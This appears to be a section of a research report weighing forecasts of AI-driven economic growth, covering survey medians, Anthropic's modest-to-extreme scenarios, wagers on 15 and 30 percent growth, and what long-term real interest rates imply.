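OpenAI's expectation that downloadable models will soon match its July agents is a forecast about what AI will be able to do. A growth forecast also requires a guess about how much more an economy would produce if AI could do those things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes that a person can expect the technology to arrive soon but spread slowly. The two guesses should be kept separate, since someone who predicts 2 percent growth because they expect AI to stall hasn't addressed whether very capable AI would bring 40 percent.

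### Growth at three levels of AI

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for the two guesses separately. They analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy), 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. It described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

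- **Slow progress:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

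An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, whether or not firms were using it. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13 percent.

The respondents then predicted American GDP growth, both overall and assuming each level of progress. The table shows the median answers for 2045 to 2049. The typical respondent gave a 10% chance that growth would fall below the range in the last column and a 10% chance that growth would exceed it.

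| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth if progress is rapid | Range if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' medians were 2 percent for slow progress and 2.8 percent for moderate progress, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

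The forecasts that assume rapid AI progress bear directly on the claim because they take the AI as given and estimate only growth. They assume a far more capable AI than one that passes exams, so people who expect 3.5 percent growth from robots that can work in any factory would hardly expect 40 percent from a system that answers questions.

The same survey's forecasts for 2025 to 2029 are much less useful. Economists predicted growth of 3.3 percent a year if AI progress is rapid, but that scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so most of the growth would come before the AI existed. By 2045, firms would have had about fifteen years to adopt it, yet the economists still expected growth of only 3.5 percent, so slow adoption can't fully explain the low forecast. In their written explanations they also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy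 and chips. They expected output per hour to grow by 4 percent a year under rapid progress, faster than GDP, because they thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050.

Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 under the economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress than under their forecasts that don't assume it. An economy growing at 40 percent a year would grow 25 percent in eight months.

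These forecasts are still opinions about something nobody has seen. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey, and the website prominently displayed past growth, which may have pulled answers towards it. The medians also don't show how extreme individual forecasts were. Bayesian Investor, one of the superforecasters, gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and predicted growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make the economy about 258 times as large. The superforecasters' median would have been the same if he had said 8 percent.

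AI has also improved a lot since the survey closed, so the 14 percent is probably out of date. The growth forecasts are less affected because they assume a given level of AI capability. In February 2026, a separate expert panel gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

Cunningham had concluded that people who disagree about growth mostly disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts. For growth up to 2030, about 84 percent of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would bring, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how likely each level was.

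Economists, then, disagree mostly about economics. But the survey included few people who expect explosive growth, and its top category may fall well short of the AI they have in mind, so Cunningham could still be right about the gap between those people and most economists. Some respondents also departed from the scenario descriptions, usually by imagining faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may therefore be about robotics. The departures also bring these respondents' forecasts closer to the kind of AI in the claim.

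### From 0.07 points to 30 percent a year

Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point of extra growth a year is close to the economists' view. Their all-things-considered forecast for the late 2040s is half a point higher than their forecast if AI progress is slow. An extra half point a year would make a country about 10 percent richer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year.

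*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes two more extreme forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade, and possibly several doublings a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, mainly expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". On his view, ordinary growth figures would not be reassuring, because the harm would come without an economic boom first.

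*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) is the widest collection of published estimates. It lists 14 estimates of extra annual growth, ranging from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 from Epoch AI's GATE simulation. Twelve are below 3 points, including those from Goldman Sachs at 1.5, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at 0.2 for Europe, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, at 0.4 to 1.3 for countries where AI affects a lot of work.

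These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because some are for TFP, some for output per hour and some for GDP. The two highest are also total growth rates rather than additions to normal growth. One is Korinek and Suh's figure of about 18 percent a year, from a scenario in which AI takes over all tasks within 20 years and wages fall by about 85 percent. The other is GATE's 30 percent. Ege Erdil, who led that work, said he didn't expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

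The 14 estimates are also not independent. The IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, both follow Acemoglu's method and reuse his 23 percent from the computer vision study. The Bank for International Settlements assumed a gain of 1.5 points a year partly because Goldman Sachs had estimated the same gain. Because an error in one borrowed number would affect several of the low estimates, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

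*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's method but changes the numbers most open to criticism. In experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, each year of progress in the best models cut the time a task took by another 8 percent. The paper assumes that this continues and that firms will pay for AI wherever it works, because running a model costs far less than a professional's salary. On these assumptions, productivity rises by about 20 percent over ten years, or 1.8 percent a year. That is roughly thirty times Acemoglu's result, but still a fairly ordinary growth rate.

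### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) explains the model behind Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 but assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI affects, how much more productive it makes that work, and how often it replaces a worker rather than helping one.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
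|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Return on capital after depreciation | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Unemployment among workers in mental jobs | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The model leaves out advances in robotics. If its extreme assumptions are right, AI without a body could bring growth of about 15 percent in one year, far more than Karger's economists expected even with capable robots. Most of the difference comes from adoption. In the extreme scenario, by 2030 people use AI for 60 percent of the work it can improve, while Korinek and colleagues start from an estimate of 10 percent in mid-2026.

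The extreme result also depends on how quickly the country can add capital. In the main version, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. The gain is 21 percent if capital is hard to add and 43 percent if it is unlimited. Faster research contributes little to the gain, because the model omits some ways in which research and automation speed each other up and assumes that physical work slows research. Korinek and colleagues say the model therefore probably underestimates the effect of faster research.

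They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would. When the researchers fed the answers into their model, the median result was growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2030.

When asked directly about growth, Karger's public sample predicted an average of 2.4 percent a year over five years. The model's 5.3 percent is for a single year, which explains part of the gap, but its average over the six years from 2024 is still about 3.4 percent a year. Either people haven't worked out what their own expectations imply, or the model overestimates the growth those expectations imply.

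### The bet on 15 percent

In August 2026, five people bet on whether American real GDP per person would rise by at least 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out the terms. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against it, staking $40,000 and $200,000 respectively. They put up four times as much as the other side, so the bet breaks even on average if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent.

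That 20 percent isn't anybody's forecast. It only suggests that one side thinks the chance is higher and the other thinks it is lower. The fast-growth side may think it is much higher, because a prize is worth less to people who expect to be rich by the time they win it. (MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, so this applies less to him.)

A recession is the most obvious thing that could make such a bet misleading. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and returned to 100 within a year, it would have grown by almost 18 percent, but people would be no better off than before. The terms prevent this by comparing each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier, so a return to 100 counts as no growth.

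But this rule can miss a real boom. Suppose output per person fell from a peak of 100 to 85, and AI then lifted it to 112 within a year. Output per person would have grown 32 percent but would be only 12 percent above the old peak, so the fast-growth side wouldn't have won yet. If the boom continued, that side would probably win within a few quarters.

The bet's result could also be misleading because the official GDP figure decides it. If the BEA began adjusting AI prices for quality as Korinek and McKelvey do, measured growth might jump much more than living standards. The bettors agreed to use the BEA's third estimate if a result falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, and to ignore later revisions once the bet is settled.

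A larger problem with using the bet to judge the claim is that its terms include no measure of what AI can do. If AI progress stalled in 2027, Moll and Ho would win without anyone having learned how highly capable AI affects growth. They would also win if the boom began in 2034. And MacAskill's side could win with growth of 16 percent, which is far below 40 percent. A better test would be a bet that both sides cancel unless AI reaches an agreed level of ability, such as completing nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

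Under Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill and his partners would win the existing bet early, in 2030. The scenario's growth rate of 15.4 percent is logarithmic, which equals nearly 17 percent in ordinary terms, or about 16 percent per person.

*Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, describes an older bet with a higher threshold. Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in some year before 2043. Barnett also wins if world energy use rises that much. The energy condition is useful because it doesn't depend on a price index, but a world economy that grew mainly through better software might not need 30 percent more energy.

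People can also bet smaller sums in Robinhood's market *US real GDP growth in 2033*. A contract that pays $1 if growth that year is 6.1 percent or more has sold for 9 cents, and one for zero growth or less has sold for 10 cents. Read literally, the first price implies about a 9 percent chance of very fast growth. But the top band covers everything from 6.1 percent up, so we can't tell from the price whether buyers expect 7 percent growth or 40 percent.

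### What interest rates should do

Bond markets involve far more money than any of these bets, and they may contain a forecast as well. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that if investors expected AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, long-term real interest rates would rise a lot. (A real rate is what a lender earns after inflation.)

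People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and many would like to borrow against their future income. Not everyone can borrow at once, so the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Economists usually write this roughly as

1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*) × (1 + *g*)^*γ* / (1 − *p*)

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is the yearly growth of their consumption and *p* is the yearly chance of extinction. The exponent *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer.

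If *ρ* is 1 percent, *γ* is 1, and everyone expects 2 percent growth and no extinction, the real rate is about 3 percent. If they expect 40 percent growth instead, it is about 41 percent. If they expect 2 percent growth and a 10 percent yearly chance of extinction, it is between 14 and 15 percent.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument, on the Effective Altruism Forum, they pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They thought this meant either that such AI was unlikely within that period or that the markets were badly wrong. But a minority chance of explosive growth hardly affects long-term rates, so low rates don't rule it out. The table uses the same formula and assumes that growth stays at 2 percent for ten years, then either remains there or jumps to 40 percent for the next twenty.

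| Chance that growth jumps to 40% | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 27.2% |

The rate rises so little because a bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which people would need the money. In a future where everyone is hundreds of times richer, another thousand dollars is worth almost nothing, so that future barely affects the price. If investors gave explosive growth a 20 percent chance, the break-even figure in the 2033 bet, the 30-year rate would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. A change in government borrowing could easily move the rate that much.

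The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds was roughly 2.5 percent in 2025. That is good evidence that investors weren't confident of explosive growth for everyone within a decade or so, but much weaker evidence about whether they gave it a one-in-ten chance.

Some critics doubt that expecting rapid growth would raise interest rates, even if investors were confident in the forecast. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of growth, for instance whether it brings more of what people already buy or things they can't buy yet. Someone who expects to be able to pay for ten extra years of healthy life in 2045 has a reason to save more now, which would push interest rates down.

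The argument also assumes that the people who lend will share in the growth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81 percent higher. Workers who expect this have no reason to borrow against future wealth, and those who expect to lose their jobs would probably save more. The return on capital in the scenario rises by less than two percentage points, although this is partly because the model does not yet link growth to the return that savers demand.

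The part about extinction seems even weaker. A household that borrows heavily because it expects the world to end will be ruined if the world doesn't end. Money is useful only in futures where people survive, so many people may sensibly plan for those.

A rise in real interest rates would by itself be weak evidence that AI will bring rapid growth, because companies borrowing to build data centres can push rates up whether or not the data centres turn out to be worth building. The strongest evidence would be a rise of several percentage points in real rates on 20- or 30-year loans, with no matching change in government borrowing and with investors saying they expected much faster growth.

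### Observations that would tell

Korinek and colleagues say that none of their three scenarios can be ruled out today, and that almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is therefore compatible with all three. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth near 1 percent a year in 2030 would fit the modest scenario, and growth near 7 percent would fit the extreme one. GDP growth of 40 percent would need TFP growth of about 25 percent.

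In the table, opponents of the claim expect AI that matches humans at mental work to bring explosive growth within about ten years. Every row assumes that AI keeps improving, because otherwise slow growth would be little evidence for or against either side. Interest rates could change before any growth occurs. Evidence from robots and research comes next, since explosive growth needs at least one of them to improve quickly, and evidence from productivity statistics will probably come last.

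| Observation | Latest value | If the claim is right | If its opponents are right | How soon it would tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth, adjusted for how hard people and machines work | Modest since the pandemic; unadjusted TFP grew about 1% a year in the five years to 2025 | Stays below about 3% a year | Passes 5% by about 2030 and keeps rising | Three to five years, because single years are unreliable |
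| Gains inside firms | Developers with AI agents made 109% more commits but 20% more releases | Finished products keep rising much less than the tasks AI speeds up | Finished output rises as fast as the tasks, in many occupations and year after year | One to three years |
| 30-year real interest rate | About 2.5% in 2025 | Moves with government borrowing and ordinary investment | Rises by several points before growth does | At any time, but other causes could explain a rise |
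| Robots in unfamiliar places | 55% success in new simulated kitchens for the best model in ScaleVLA's tests | Stays far below the same models' exam scores | Approaches human reliability in real homes without new training | One to three years |
| Research output | AI may have raised AI researchers' productivity by 9% per point of capability, against roughly 15% for progress to sustain itself | More code, papers and proofs, but algorithms and other technologies improve at their old pace | AI research passes the threshold, then medicines, materials and machines improve faster too | One to two years for AI research, five to ten for the rest |
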